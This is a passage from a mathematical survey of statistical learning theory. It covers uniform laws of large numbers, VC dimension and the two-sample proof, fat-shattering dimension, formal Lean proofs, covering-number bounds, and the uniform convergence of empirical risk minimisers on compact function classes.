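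The proof that pointwise convergence and equicontinuity imply uniform convergence is Jennrich's with the probabilistic work removed. Finitely many balls of radius δ cover Θ. Pointwise convergence bounds the gap between Rₙ and R at the centres, and equicontinuity extends the bound to the rest of each ball. Conversely, uniform convergence implies equicontinuity because the change in Rₙ between two parameters is at most the change in R plus 2Δ, where Δ is the supremum of |Rₙ − R| over Θ. Since R is continuous and Θ is compact, R changes little over short distances, and so does Rₙ when Δ is small.

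Pointwise convergence of Rₙ to R still allows a narrow spike in Rₙ − R. Suppose that on [0,1] the spike has height 1, a base from 0 to 2/n and a peak at 1/n. At every fixed θ the difference is eventually zero, but Δ = 1 for every n. Equicontinuity rules out such spikes because they get steeper without limit as n grows. One way to prove equicontinuity is to find random numbers Bₙ, bounded in probability, such that the values of Rₙ at any two parameters differ by at most Bₙ times the distance between them.

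Newey's theorem applies even when Rₙ is not an average of independent terms. Independence is used only to prove pointwise convergence, which other laws of large numbers, such as those for dependent data, can also establish. When a loss compares two examples at a time, the empirical risk is an average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which are not independent because each example appears in n − 1 of them. Pointwise convergence is a classical result for such averages, and Newey obtains uniform convergence by also assuming a bound on how fast the loss on a pair can change with θ.

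Newey writes that compactness is difficult to do without, but Shi proves the sufficient direction for any bounded parameter set in finite dimensions, closed or not. This is consistent with the failure of sin(x/θ) on (0,1]. Near θ = 0, arbitrarily small changes in θ can change the sample average of that loss by a large amount, so no single δ works on the whole interval. When a single δ does work, finitely many balls of radius δ cover the bounded set, which is all the proof needs from the set.

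## Uniform convergence from the size of the hypothesis class, 1971 to 1997

Jennrich's proof covers the parameter set with finitely many balls and needs the loss to change little within each ball. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved a uniform law for classifiers without covering the parameter set or assuming continuity. Two classifiers that label a sample identically have the same empirical risk on it, even if their parameters are far apart. Since even an infinite class can label a given sample in only finitely many ways, it can be treated as finite on that sample. They had a draft of the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

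Their measure of size is the growth function m(n), the largest number of different labellings that the class can give to n inputs. On a line, a threshold can lie to the left of all n inputs, to the right of them all, or in one of the n − 1 gaps between them, so m(n) = n + 1. For the class of all functions from [0,1] to {−1, +1}, m(n) = 2ⁿ. The theorem says that for the 0–1 loss, any distribution P and any n ≥ 2/ε²,

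P(Δ > ε) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8).

The inputs can come from any set on which a probability distribution exists.

### The two-sample proof

Adding up failure probabilities, as for a finite class, does not work directly for labellings, because classifiers that agree on the sample can disagree elsewhere and so can have different population risks despite having the same empirical risk. The proof therefore first removes the population risk from the problem.

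1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from P. Suppose that on the first sample some classifier f has an empirical risk more than ε away from R(f). The second sample is independent of the choice of f. By Chebyshev's inequality, its empirical risk for f lies within ε/2 of R(f) with probability at least 1 − 1/(nε²), which is at least 1/2 when n ≥ 2/ε². The two empirical risks of f then differ by more than ε/2. So P(Δ > ε) is at most twice the probability that some classifier has empirical risks at least ε/2 apart on the two samples.
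2. Pair each example of the first sample with one of the second, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two change places. All 2n examples are independent draws from P, so the swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged. We can therefore hold the 2n examples fixed and calculate probabilities over the coins alone. For one classifier, the difference between the two empirical risks is an average of n terms between −1 and 1 whose signs depend on the coins. By Hoeffding's inequality, it reaches ε/2 in size with probability at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8).
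3. Classifiers that label the 2n inputs identically have the same difference for every outcome of the coins. There are at most m(2n) labellings, so the probability that any classifier reaches ε/2 is at most 2·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8). Step 1 doubles this.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all orderings of the 2n examples. Later versions of the proof, such as the one in Bartlett and Lugosi's *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means* (1998), use coin tosses instead.

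For thresholds on the line with n = 100,000 and ε = 0.05, m(2n) is 200,001 and ε²n/8 is 31.25. The bound is 4 × 200,001 × exp(−31.25), or about 2 in 100 million, and it holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, including those with noisy labels. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 3,500, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The bound drops below 5% only at about 51,000 examples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier gives a bound of 5% at about 740.

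The swapping argument gives a much tighter bound if the class contains a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier with risk above ε makes no errors on the first sample. If nε ≥ 8, it makes at least nε/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. If it makes k errors among the 2n examples, the coin flips put all of them in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−k). The probability that any classifier in the class has risk above ε but makes no errors on the first sample is therefore at most 2·m(2n)·2^(−nε/2). For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this bounds the excess risk of the ERM below 0.004 with 95% confidence, whereas the 1971 bound and the basic inequality together give a bound of 0.21. Bartlett and Lugosi give a bound that covers the cases in between. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample size it requires grows like 1/ε when the best classifier in the class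 is perfect and like 1/ε² when its risk is a fixed positive number.

### The VC dimension

The bound tends to zero only if m(2n) grows more slowly than the exponential factor shrinks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most a polynomial in n. The VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, decides which. If d is infinite, m(n) is always 2ⁿ. If it is finite, then

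m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. This sharp form bears the names of Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who published it in 1972.

The proof is by induction, much as in the 1971 paper. It sets aside the last of n inputs and considers the labellings the class gives the other n − 1. Of these, b allow both labels for the last input, and the rest allow only one. The number of labellings of all n inputs is therefore the number for the n − 1 inputs, plus b. The b labellings cannot include every labelling of any d inputs, because the class would then label those d inputs and the last one in every way, which a class of dimension d cannot do. So b is at most the bound for n − 1 inputs and dimension d − 1. Adding this to the bound for n − 1 inputs and dimension d gives the bound for n and d.

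*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives the VC dimension of linear classifiers with p input coordinates as p + 1. In the plane it is 3, so linear classifiers can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points. For any finite d, the failure probabilities have a finite sum over n, so Δ tends to zero with probability one. For thresholds, this gives the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem again, with a rate of convergence.

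### Compact inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose the inputs and the threshold can be any real numbers. The class can give a single input either label, but for two inputs it cannot label the left one +1 and the right one −1, so its VC dimension is 1. ERM is consistent even if the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Neither the input domain nor the parameter set is compact, and the classifiers are discontinuous.

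Now let the inputs lie in [0,1], and let the classifier with frequency ω > 0 output +1 where sin(ωx) ≥ 0 and −1 elsewhere. The class has one parameter, like the thresholds, but its VC dimension is infinite. For the first n of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however large n is, some ω produces any chosen labels. That ω is π times the sum of 1, plus 10 if the first input is to have label −1, plus 100 if the second is, plus 1,000 if the third is, and so on.

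For the labels −1, +1, −1, this gives ω = 1,011π. At the three inputs, ωx equals 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as required. In general, the amounts added for later inputs contribute even multiples of π, which do not affect the sine, and the input's own amount contributes π or nothing. The remainder is positive and below 0.12π, too small to change the sign.

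ERM over this class can fail as it does with the memorising classifier. Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1] and let every label be +1, so ω = 1 classifies perfectly. For almost every sample, there are arbitrarily high frequencies at which the sine is positive at all n inputs, by Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation. At a very high frequency, the sine is negative on about half of [0,1]. Some empirical risk minimisers therefore have a population risk close to 1/2 for every n, although the domain is compact and the curves are smooth.

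Limiting the frequency makes the VC dimension finite in this example. If ω is at most 100, the sine crosses zero at most 31 times between 0 and 1, so it cannot give alternating labels to more than 32 inputs, and the VC dimension is at most 32. But a compact parameter set is not enough in general. The functions θ·sin(x/θ) for θ in (0,1], together with the zero function at θ = 0, are jointly continuous in x and θ on compact sets, yet their signs are those of sin(x/θ), where the frequency 1/θ has no upper limit. Jennrich's law applies to the squared loss of these functions, but no uniform law holds for the 0–1 loss of their signs, because the sign ignores how small the high-frequency functions are.

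### One distribution or all of them

The growth function counts labellings on the worst possible set of inputs, which P may almost never produce. For a given P, Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead averaged over random samples. Let N be the number of labellings that the class can give to the random sample, and let H(n) be the expected value of log₂N, which is at most n bits. They called H(n) the entropy of the class, and later writers call it the VC entropy. Their second main theorem is that Δ tends to zero in probability under P exactly when H(n)/n tends to zero.

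Sufficiency follows from the two-sample proof. For large n, (log₂N)/n is close to the limit of H(n)/n on nearly every sample. If that limit is zero, N grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, so N·exp(−ε²n/8) tends to zero. For the converse, suppose the limit is c > 0. The counting lemma then implies that nearly every large sample contains a subset, making up a fixed fraction of its inputs, that the class can label in every way. However the coins divide the 2n examples, some classifier errs on every input in this subset that falls in the first half and on none that falls in the second. For most splits, its errors on the remaining examples divide roughly evenly, so the gap between its empirical risks on the two halves does not shrink to zero as n grows.

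The sine classifiers with uniform inputs have H(n)/n = 1, the largest possible value, because they can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of almost every sample. According to Miguel Veganzones's lecture slides on Vapnik's 1995 book, if H(n)/n tends to a value c between 0 and 1, the class can fit practically any sequence of labels on a region of the example space with probability c. Vapnik compared such a class to an unfalsifiable theory in Karl Popper's sense. When c = 1, the smallest empirical risk is zero whatever the labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is good.

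Vapnik notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even when H(n)/n tends to zero. He gives a stronger condition that guarantees exponentially small failure probabilities under P, namely that the logarithm of the expected value of N, divided by n, tends to zero. Whether this condition is also necessary was an open question in 1999. Replacing the expected value of N with m(n) gives a condition that does not depend on P and holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

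Vapnik describes this last condition as necessary and sufficient for consistency under any distribution, but it is necessary only if one sample size has to work for all distributions. For example, the class of all yes/no classifiers on the positive integers has infinite VC dimension. Under any fixed P, however, the number k of distinct integers in the sample grows more slowly than n. The class can produce only 2^k labellings of the sample, so H(n)/n tends to zero and ERM is consistent for every P.

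Finite VC dimension is necessary for any learning algorithm when one sample size must work for every distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) proved this in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* for the PAC model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984 without reference to the VC dimension. If a class can label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, then for any learner and any sample size fixed in advance, the "no free lunch" theorem gives a distribution on one of those sets for which the learner fails. So for classification, if any algorithm can learn a class in the PAC sense, ERM can too.

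### The key theorem of 1989

Uniform convergence is sufficient for the consistency of ERM. In 1989 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a converse, which Vapnik calls the key theorem of learning theory. It uses a stricter definition of consistency than the usual one, requiring both the population risk and the empirical risk of the empirical risk minimiser to tend to the smallest population risk in the class.

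Even this definition admits uninformative cases. Suppose ERM fails on a class, and we add one model whose loss is lower than every other model's on every example. ERM now always picks the new model and is consistent, although it would still fail on the rest of the class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis excluded such trivial consistency by testing parts of the class separately. ERM is non-trivially consistent if, for every number c that leaves at least one model with population risk above c, the smallest empirical risk among those models converges in probability to their smallest population risk (or to the greatest lower bound, if there is no smallest). A high enough c excludes the added model, so the failure on the rest of the class reappears.

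The theorem assumes that the population risks of all models lie between two finite numbers A and B. ERM is then non-trivially consistent exactly when

P(sup [R(f) − Rₙ(f)] > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0,

where the supremum runs over all models in the class. This is one-sided uniform convergence. It forbids models that look much better on the sample than they are, but it allows models that look much worse.

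One direction of the proof resembles the basic inequality. In each part of the class, one-sided convergence keeps the smallest empirical risk from falling far below the smallest population risk, and the law of large numbers, applied to one good model, keeps it from staying far above.

For the other direction, choose finitely many levels c from just below A up to B, spaced less than ε/2 apart, and apply non-trivial consistency to the models above each level. For large n, with high probability, no model above level c has an empirical risk below c − ε/2. Every model's population risk is less than ε/2 above some such level, so its empirical risk is less than ε below its population risk. Because the risk lies between A and B, finitely many intervals cover its possible values, just as finitely many balls cover the parameters in the compactness proofs.

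When used as losses, Wolf's functions from the first section, which equal 1 on a finite set of real numbers and 0 elsewhere, show that the concepts differ. Under a continuous P, Δ = 1 for every n. But every population risk is 0, so no model's empirical risk is below its population risk. One-sided convergence therefore holds, and ERM is non-trivially consistent. If the loss values 0 and 1 are swapped, every model has population risk 1, so the excess risk is always 0 and ERM always finds a best model. However, the smallest empirical risk is 0 for every sample, so it does not converge to the population risk of 1, and ERM fails Vapnik's definition.

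Vapnik concludes that any theory of the convergence of ERM "must be a worst case analysis" over the class. This follows under his definition of convergence, which also requires the minimiser's empirical risk to approach its population risk, but not if only the excess risk must converge to zero. Outside classification, some problems are learnable without uniform convergence.

### Real-valued functions

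Counting labellings works because a classifier has only two possible outputs. Real-valued functions can take infinitely many different sets of values on even one input, so the count has to ignore small differences. For a sample of n inputs, the covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them at all n inputs. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1981) showed that, for bounded functions, uniform convergence under one distribution holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the covering number, divided by n, tends to zero at every scale. Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn later proved the version for all distributions at once, which replaces the expectation with the largest value over all samples of size n.

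Covering numbers can be hard to calculate, and these theorems offered no simple counterpart to the VC dimension. David Pollard had proposed one in which a class shatters a set of inputs if each input x can be given a reference level s(x) such that the functions in the class lie above or below these levels in every combination. Uniform convergence holds over all distributions if the resulting dimension is finite, but it can also hold when the dimension is infinite, because functions can shatter a set even if they differ from the reference levels by arbitrarily small amounts.

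Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire added a margin γ > 0. A class γ-shatters a set of inputs if each input x can be given a level s(x) such that, for every division of the inputs into high and low, some function in the class is at least s(x) + γ at each high input and at most s(x) − γ at each low one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of inputs that the class γ-shatters.

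Alon, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, proved that a class of functions with values in [0,1] has uniform convergence over all distributions exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale γ. If the dimension is finite at a single scale γ, the largest gap between sample averages and means eventually stays below a constant times γ, and their proof gives a constant of at most 24. If the dimension is infinite at that scale, no sample size guarantees a gap smaller than γ. A user who needs only moderate accuracy can therefore use a class whose dimension is infinite at finer scales.

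Their example is the class of all functions f on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ exp(−x). At each integer x, the possible values of f(x) form an interval of length exp(−x), which has room for a margin of γ on both sides of a level only if exp(−x) ≥ 2γ. The dimension at scale γ is therefore ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down, which is 3 for γ = 0.01 and 8 for γ = 0.0001. This is finite for every γ > 0, even though the class has infinite Pollard dimension.

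To prove the theorem, Alon and colleagues round the function values to a grid with b levels and generalise the Sauer–Shelah lemma to functions on n inputs with b possible values. For a fixed dimension and grid, a set of functions in which every two differ by at least two levels at some input has at most n raised to a power of order log n members. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but its logarithm is only of order (log n)², which tends to zero when divided by n, so the swapping argument still works.

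The fat-shattering dimension also connects this theory with compactness. If a class γ-shatters k inputs, it contains 2ᵏ functions, any two of which differ by at least 2γ at some input. No ball of radius less than γ in the largest-difference distance can contain two of them, so if N such balls cover the class, it can γ-shatter at most log₂N inputs. The compact classes of continuous functions that Cucker and Smale study therefore have finite dimension at every scale, and so do the functions θ·sin(x/θ). The functions sin(ωx) with unlimited ω have infinite dimension at every scale below 1, even though each is a continuous function from the compact domain [0,1] to [−1,1].

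In regression with bounded labels, finite dimension at every scale makes learning possible even when the class does not contain the true regression function. Kearns and Schapire had shown that this condition is necessary when the label is 0 or 1 and the learner has to estimate the probability that it is 1. Alon and colleagues proved that the condition is also sufficient, settling a question Kearns and Schapire had left open.

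### Measurability and machine-checked proofs

The 1971 proof needs no topology, but the event Δ > ε must have a probability. This event is a union over all models in the class, and an uncountable union of measurable sets may not be measurable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that Δ is a random variable. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, point out that the 1989 proof of the equivalence between PAC learnability and finite VC dimension and all later proofs rely on measurability conditions.

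*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) weakens the condition that Krapp and Wirth use. They require the largest difference between the two empirical risks to be Borel measurable, which implies that the bad event in the two-sample proof is a Borel set, meaning a set built from open sets by countable operations. Gupta shows that the bad event need only differ from a Borel set by a set of probability zero. When some classifier in the class is perfect, this holds whenever the parameter and the input each range over a space such as the real line or Euclidean space, which need not be compact, and the classifier's output is a Borel function of the two together.

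The two conditions differ for a class that contains the constant function 0 and, for each point a in a set A, the function that equals 1 only at a. Gupta chooses an A that is not Borel but is a continuous image of a Borel set. When each sample has one example and the true labels are 0, the bad event is that the second input lies in A and differs from the first. This event is not Borel, but it has a well-defined probability under every distribution.

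Gupta wrote these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They are part of *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (2026), a library of 354 theorems with no unproved steps. He built it using AI-driven proof search under human guidance. Its main theorem is that, for yes/no classifiers, PAC learnability, finite VC dimension and the polynomial bound on the growth function are equivalent to each other and to two further conditions. One is that a small part of the sample can always encode a classifier that fits the whole sample. The other is that the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures its ability to fit random labels, vanishes at a rate that does not depend on P.

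An earlier Lean proof by Tassarotti and colleagues (2021) covered only the learnability of threshold classifiers, and even that involved measure-theoretic subtleties that do not appear in pen-and-paper proofs. The *FormalSLT* library (2026) contains VC bounds on Δ and on the excess risk of ERM for the 0–1 loss, and the *AI4SLT* library (2026) develops the theory of covering numbers for real-valued functions. Some new theorems are now published with formal proofs. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), which extends the theory to more than two labels, includes Lean proofs of its main upper and lower bounds, although the proof of the lower bound assumes one combinatorial lemma from earlier work in all but the smallest case.

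## What a compact input domain guarantees, 2001 to 2018

VC bounds depend on the number of labellings and not on distances between inputs, so assuming a compact domain adds nothing to them. Compactness matters when the models are continuous functions. Cucker and Smale, whose paper appeared online in October 2001 and in print in 2002, developed their theory for this case, using the squared loss. Besides the compact domain X and the compact class F in C(X) introduced earlier, they assume that |f(x) − y| ≤ M with probability one for every f in F.

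### From compact inputs to finite covers

A class of functions is equicontinuous if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every function in the class changes by less than ε between inputs less than δ apart. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, if X is compact, finitely many balls of any given radius cover a class in C(X) exactly when the class is bounded and equicontinuous. If the class is also closed, it is compact.

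These conditions give a finite cover of the class. Given ε and the corresponding δ, finitely many balls of radius δ cover X because X is compact. We can record each function's values at the centres of these balls, rounded down to multiples of ε. Only finitely many records are possible, since there are finitely many centres and the values are bounded. Two functions with the same record differ by less than ε at each centre. Each changes by less than ε between an input and the nearest centre, so they differ by less than 3ε everywhere. One function for each record that occurs is therefore enough to form the cover.

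A compact input domain guarantees only the finite set of centres. Equicontinuity requires a further condition, such as a limit on the slope of the functions or a compact set of weights. Mendelson (2003), in *A Few Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*, considers all continuous functions on [0,1] with values between −1 and 1. The domain is compact and the class is bounded, but no single δ works for all its functions. If the labels come from some yes/no function T, the class contains functions as close to T on average as we like. For any sample, it also contains a continuous version of the memorising classifier, a function that matches T on every sample input but has a mean squared error arbitrarily close to 1.

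### Cucker and Smale's bound

Finite covers extend the argument for finite classes to infinite ones. The two squared losses of f and g on one example differ by

(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² = (f(x) − g(x))·[(f(x) − y) + (g(x) − y)],

which is at most 2M times the largest difference between f and g. Both the empirical and the population risk change by at most this amount between f and g, so the gap between the two risks changes by at most 4M times the largest difference.

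Write N(F, r) for the covering number of F at radius r, with the centres of the balls in F. Cover F with N(F, ε/(8M)) balls. Within a ball, the gap differs from its value at the centre by at most ε/2. If some model in F has a gap above ε, the centre of its ball has a gap above ε/2. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but uses the variance of the losses, limits the probability of this for each centre. Adding up these probabilities gives

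P(Δ > ε) ≤ 2·N(F, ε/(8M))·exp(−nε² / [4(2σ² + M²ε/3)]),

where σ² is the largest variance of the squared loss over the class. Combining this with the basic inequality halves ε, and the ERM's excess risk is at most ε with probability at least

1 − 2·N(F, ε/(16M))·exp(−nε² / [8(4σ² + M²ε/3)]).

To make the failure probability at most δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ [8(4σ² + M²ε/3)/ε²]·[ln(2N(F, ε/(16M))) + ln(1/δ)].

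For a convex class, Cucker and Smale replace the failure probability with N(F, ε/(24M))·exp(−nε/(288M²)), whose exponent contains ε instead of ε². The improvement comes from the curvature of the squared loss on a convex class. If a model has small excess risk, the difference between its loss and that of f\* has a small variance, so Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound.

### The cost in high dimension

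A function from [0,1] to [0,1] is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Each such function can be summarised by a list of its values at grid points h/L apart, rounded down to multiples of h. From one grid point to the next, the rounded value stays the same or changes by h, so there are at most (1/h + 1)·3^(L/h) lists when L/h is a whole number. Two functions with the same list differ by less than 2h everywhere, so the logarithm of the covering number at radius ε grows no faster than a constant times L/ε.

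With labels in [0,1], M is 1 and σ² is at most 1/4. For L = 1, an excess risk of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the general bound requires about 300,000 examples. The bound for convex classes, which also applies to this class, requires about 1.5 million because of its large constant. It requires fewer examples than the general bound only when ε is below about 0.02.

On the cube [0,1]ᵈ, a grid with spacing of about ε/L has about (L/ε)ᵈ points, and the logarithm of the covering number grows at the same rate, up to factors that depend on d. When L/ε = 10, (L/ε)ᵈ is 10 for d = 1 and 10 billion for d = 10.

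Tent-shaped functions give a matching lower bound on the covering number. If L/(2ε) is a whole number, the cube divides into (L/(2ε))ᵈ cells of side 2ε/L. On each cell, a tent starts from 1/2 at the edge and rises or falls by ε at the centre. Every choice of directions gives an L-Lipschitz function, and any two of these functions differ by 2ε at the centre of some cell, so no ball of radius less than ε can contain both. The covering number at any such radius is therefore at least 2 to the power (L/(2ε))ᵈ. At L/ε = 10, this exponent is 5 for d = 1 and 9,765,625 for d = 10. In ten dimensions, the general bound with the same L, accuracy and confidence requires at least 6 × 10²¹ examples.

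The dependence on dimension is inherent in the problem. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are five cells in one dimension and 9,765,625 in ten. Any sample with fewer examples than cells leaves some cell empty. If the direction of each tent is random, the data contain no information about the tent in that cell, and any prediction at the cell's centre is wrong by at least 0.1 with probability at least 1/2.

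Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) developed the theory of covering numbers in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, long before learning theorists needed it. Covering numbers depend heavily on the kind of class. By Wolf's estimate, a ball of radius r in p-dimensional space has a covering number between (r/ε)ᵖ and (3r/ε)ᵖ, so for p = 10 and r/ε = 10 its natural logarithm is between 23 and 34. A class with ten parameters, in which each function changes in proportion to its parameters, has a covering number of about this size regardless of the number of input coordinates.

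Smoothness also helps. For functions with s square-integrable derivatives on a domain in d dimensions, where s > d/2, Cucker and Smale bound the logarithm by a quantity that grows like (1/ε) to the power d/s. They call such results "dimension-free" because they don't depend on the number of parameters, which is infinite here. The bound still depends on the number of input coordinates and on a constant determined by the domain and s, for which they give no value.

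The covering bound is also loose for a reason unrelated to dimension. It uses a cover at one scale and adds up the failure probabilities of all the centres, although neighbouring centres nearly always fail together. Mendelson calls this step "horribly loose". Richard Dudley's remedy, which Wolf proves, uses covers at many scales. It writes each function as a coarse approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections, and the many corrections at fine scales contribute little because each is small. The result is a bound on the Rademacher complexity of

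4ε + (12/√n)·∫ √(ln N(F, β)) dβ,

where the integral runs from ε up to the size of the largest function and ε can be chosen freely. The expected value of Δ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

For Lipschitz functions on [0,1], the cover at one scale bounds Δ at order n^(−1/3), and Dudley's bound improves this to n^(−1/2). In ten dimensions the improvement is only from n^(−1/12) to n^(−1/10), so a thousand times as much data halves Dudley's bound.

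### Convergence uniform over inputs

A compact class gives consistency, which many non-compact classes also have, and makes the learned function approach the best one uniformly over all inputs.

**Theorem.** Let X be compact, let the labels lie in a closed bounded interval, let F be a non-empty compact subset of C(X), and let the loss be continuous in the label and the prediction. Suppose the input distribution has support X, and any two population risk minimisers in F agree with probability one on a fresh input. Then F contains exactly one population risk minimiser f\*, and the largest difference between f̂ and f\* over X tends to zero with probability one, whichever ERM the algorithm picks.

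The proof has three steps.

1. *The risks converge.* A compact class is bounded, so all the labels and predictions together lie in a compact rectangle, on which the loss is uniformly continuous. For every ε > 0 there is therefore a radius r such that two functions within r of each other have losses within ε on every possible example. Finitely many balls of radius r cover F. By the law of large numbers, the gap at every centre is eventually below ε, so Δ is eventually below 3ε.
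2. *The minimiser is unique.* The population risk R is continuous on the compact class F, so a minimiser exists. Suppose two minimisers differ at an input x. Being continuous, they also differ on an open region around x. This region has positive probability because x lies in the support, which contradicts the assumption that the minimisers agree with probability one.
3. *The functions converge.* Fix ρ > 0. The functions in F at distance ρ or more from f\* form a compact set. As with parameters in the earlier theorem on convergence of minimisers, R exceeds R(f\*) on this set by at least some η > 0. Once 2Δ < η, the basic inequality places the ERM within ρ of f\*.

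For squared loss and a convex class, a lemma of Cucker and Smale proves the assumption that minimisers agree with probability one. If two minimisers differed with positive probability, their average would have lower risk than either. The same reasoning applies to any loss strictly convex in the prediction. The compact classes of neural networks described earlier are usually not convex, so uniqueness must still be assumed for them. The theorem concerns only the functions, so the weights need not be unique.

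Without equicontinuity, compact inputs, full support and a unique minimiser do not guarantee that empirical risk minimisers converge uniformly to the population risk minimiser. Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1] and all labels be 0. The class contains the zero function and, for k = 2, 3, 4, …, a spike of height 1 with its base from 0 to 2/k and its peak at 1/k. The zero function is the only population risk minimiser. But for every sample, some spikes lie to the left of all the inputs. These spikes also fit the sample perfectly, so the algorithm may pick one of them. The risk of such a spike tends to zero as the sample grows, but its largest difference from the zero function is always 1.

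### Inputs outside the support

Full support means that every open region of X has positive probability. If the distribution misses a region, a rich class has many population risk minimisers. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1/2] but the domain is [0,1], all labels are 0, and the class contains the 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1,1]. Every function in the class that is zero on [0, 1/2] has zero risk. To the right of 1/2 it may rise or fall with slope up to 1, so at x = 1 it can have any value from −1/2 to 1/2, however large the sample.

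The theorem still applies on the support, which is compact because it is a closed subset of X. If the minimisers agree with probability one, f̂ converges to their common values uniformly over the support. Two L-Lipschitz functions that agree on the support can differ by up to 2Lr at a distance r from it, so the Lipschitz condition allows some extrapolation to nearby inputs, but the extrapolation becomes less precise as r grows. A class whose functions can change abruptly outside the support allows none. Odunlami and colleagues show that, for this reason, a good and a bad classifier can be indistinguishable on generated training data.

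The ERM still approaches the set of minimisers, as in the earlier case of several best parameters. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) notes that this is true under every distribution when the parameter set is compact, though no single rate holds for all of them. If a proportion q of the inputs in the example above now falls between 1/2 and 1, the distribution has full support on the domain and the zero function is the only minimiser. But when q is small, a sample much smaller than 1/q will probably contain no input above 1/2, and the ERM may still be wrong by 1/2 at x = 1.

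### How the input density sets the rate

Under squared loss, a small excess risk limits the largest difference between f̂ and f\* if the class is a convex set of L-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] and the input density is at least c everywhere. The difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, so if the functions differ by h at some input, they differ by at least h/2 at every input within h/(4L) of it. Even at the edge of the domain, these inputs have probability at least ch/(4L). Because the class is convex, the excess risk is at least the mean squared difference between the functions, and so at least ch³/(16L). With L = c = 1 and an excess risk of 0.0001, the largest difference is therefore at most 0.12. With c = 0.01, the bound rises to 0.54.

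The cube root makes this method pessimistic. Least squares over Lipschitz functions on an interval has excess risk of order n^(−2/3), which the calculation turns into a largest error of order n^(−2/9). Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, prove a much better rate. They fit 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] to labels with normal noise, and assume that the true function has a slope limit strictly below 1. They also require that doubling the length of a short interval never multiplies its probability by more than a constant. With high probability, the error at every input x is then at most a constant times t(x), the solution of

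t²·P(an input falls within t of x) = (ln n)/n.

If the density p is smooth enough and not too small, t(x) is of order ((ln n)/(n·p(x)))^(1/3). About n·p(x)·t examples lie within t of x, so averaging their labels leaves a noise error of about 1/√(n·p(x)·t). The function may also change by t over this distance, which adds a second error. The two errors are equal when t = (1/(n·p(x)))^(1/3), which is the rate above without its logarithm.

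To prove the result, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov suppose that the fitted function is too far from the true function near some input. They construct a small local change that lowers the sum of squared errors, so the fitted function cannot be the ERM. They also prove that no other method can improve on t(x) by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

A hundredfold lower density makes the error about 4.6 times as large. The density can be zero at a single point without destroying full support. If it falls to zero as the square of the distance from that point, the error there is of order ((ln n)/n)^(1/5). Ignoring constants, a million examples give an error of 0.11 at such a point and 0.02 where the density is 1. Full support guarantees that the error tends to zero everywhere as n grows, but accurate predictions in a rarely sampled region may require many examples.

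### The whole real line

If the inputs can be any real number, bounded Lipschitz functions no longer form a compact class. For example, the 1-Lipschitz functions from the real line to [0,1] are bounded and equicontinuous, and lack only a compact domain. For every integer k, this class contains a tent function of height 1 that is centred at 2k and falls to zero at 2k − 1 and 2k + 1. Any two of these tent functions differ by 1 somewhere, so finitely many balls of radius less than 1/2 cannot cover them.

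ERM over this class is nevertheless consistent for each fixed P, because nearly all the probability of P lies in some compact interval. Let the labels lie in [0,1], take squared loss, and choose K so that an input falls outside [−K, K] with probability at most ε. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, there are finitely many functions g₁, …, gₘ such that every f in the class is within ε of one of them on [−K, K]. The squared loss of f is then within 2ε of the loss of that gᵢ when the input is in the interval, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. These lower and upper bounds on the loss of f form a bracket whose expected width is at most 5ε.

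Since there are only m brackets, the law of large numbers implies that the sample averages of all their lower and upper bounds are eventually within ε of their expected values. The empirical risk of every f lies between the averages for its bracket, so Δ is at most 6ε. *Optimal Regularization for a Data Source* (2022) states the general form of this law, which holds for any class that can be covered by finitely many brackets, however small their expected width is required to be.

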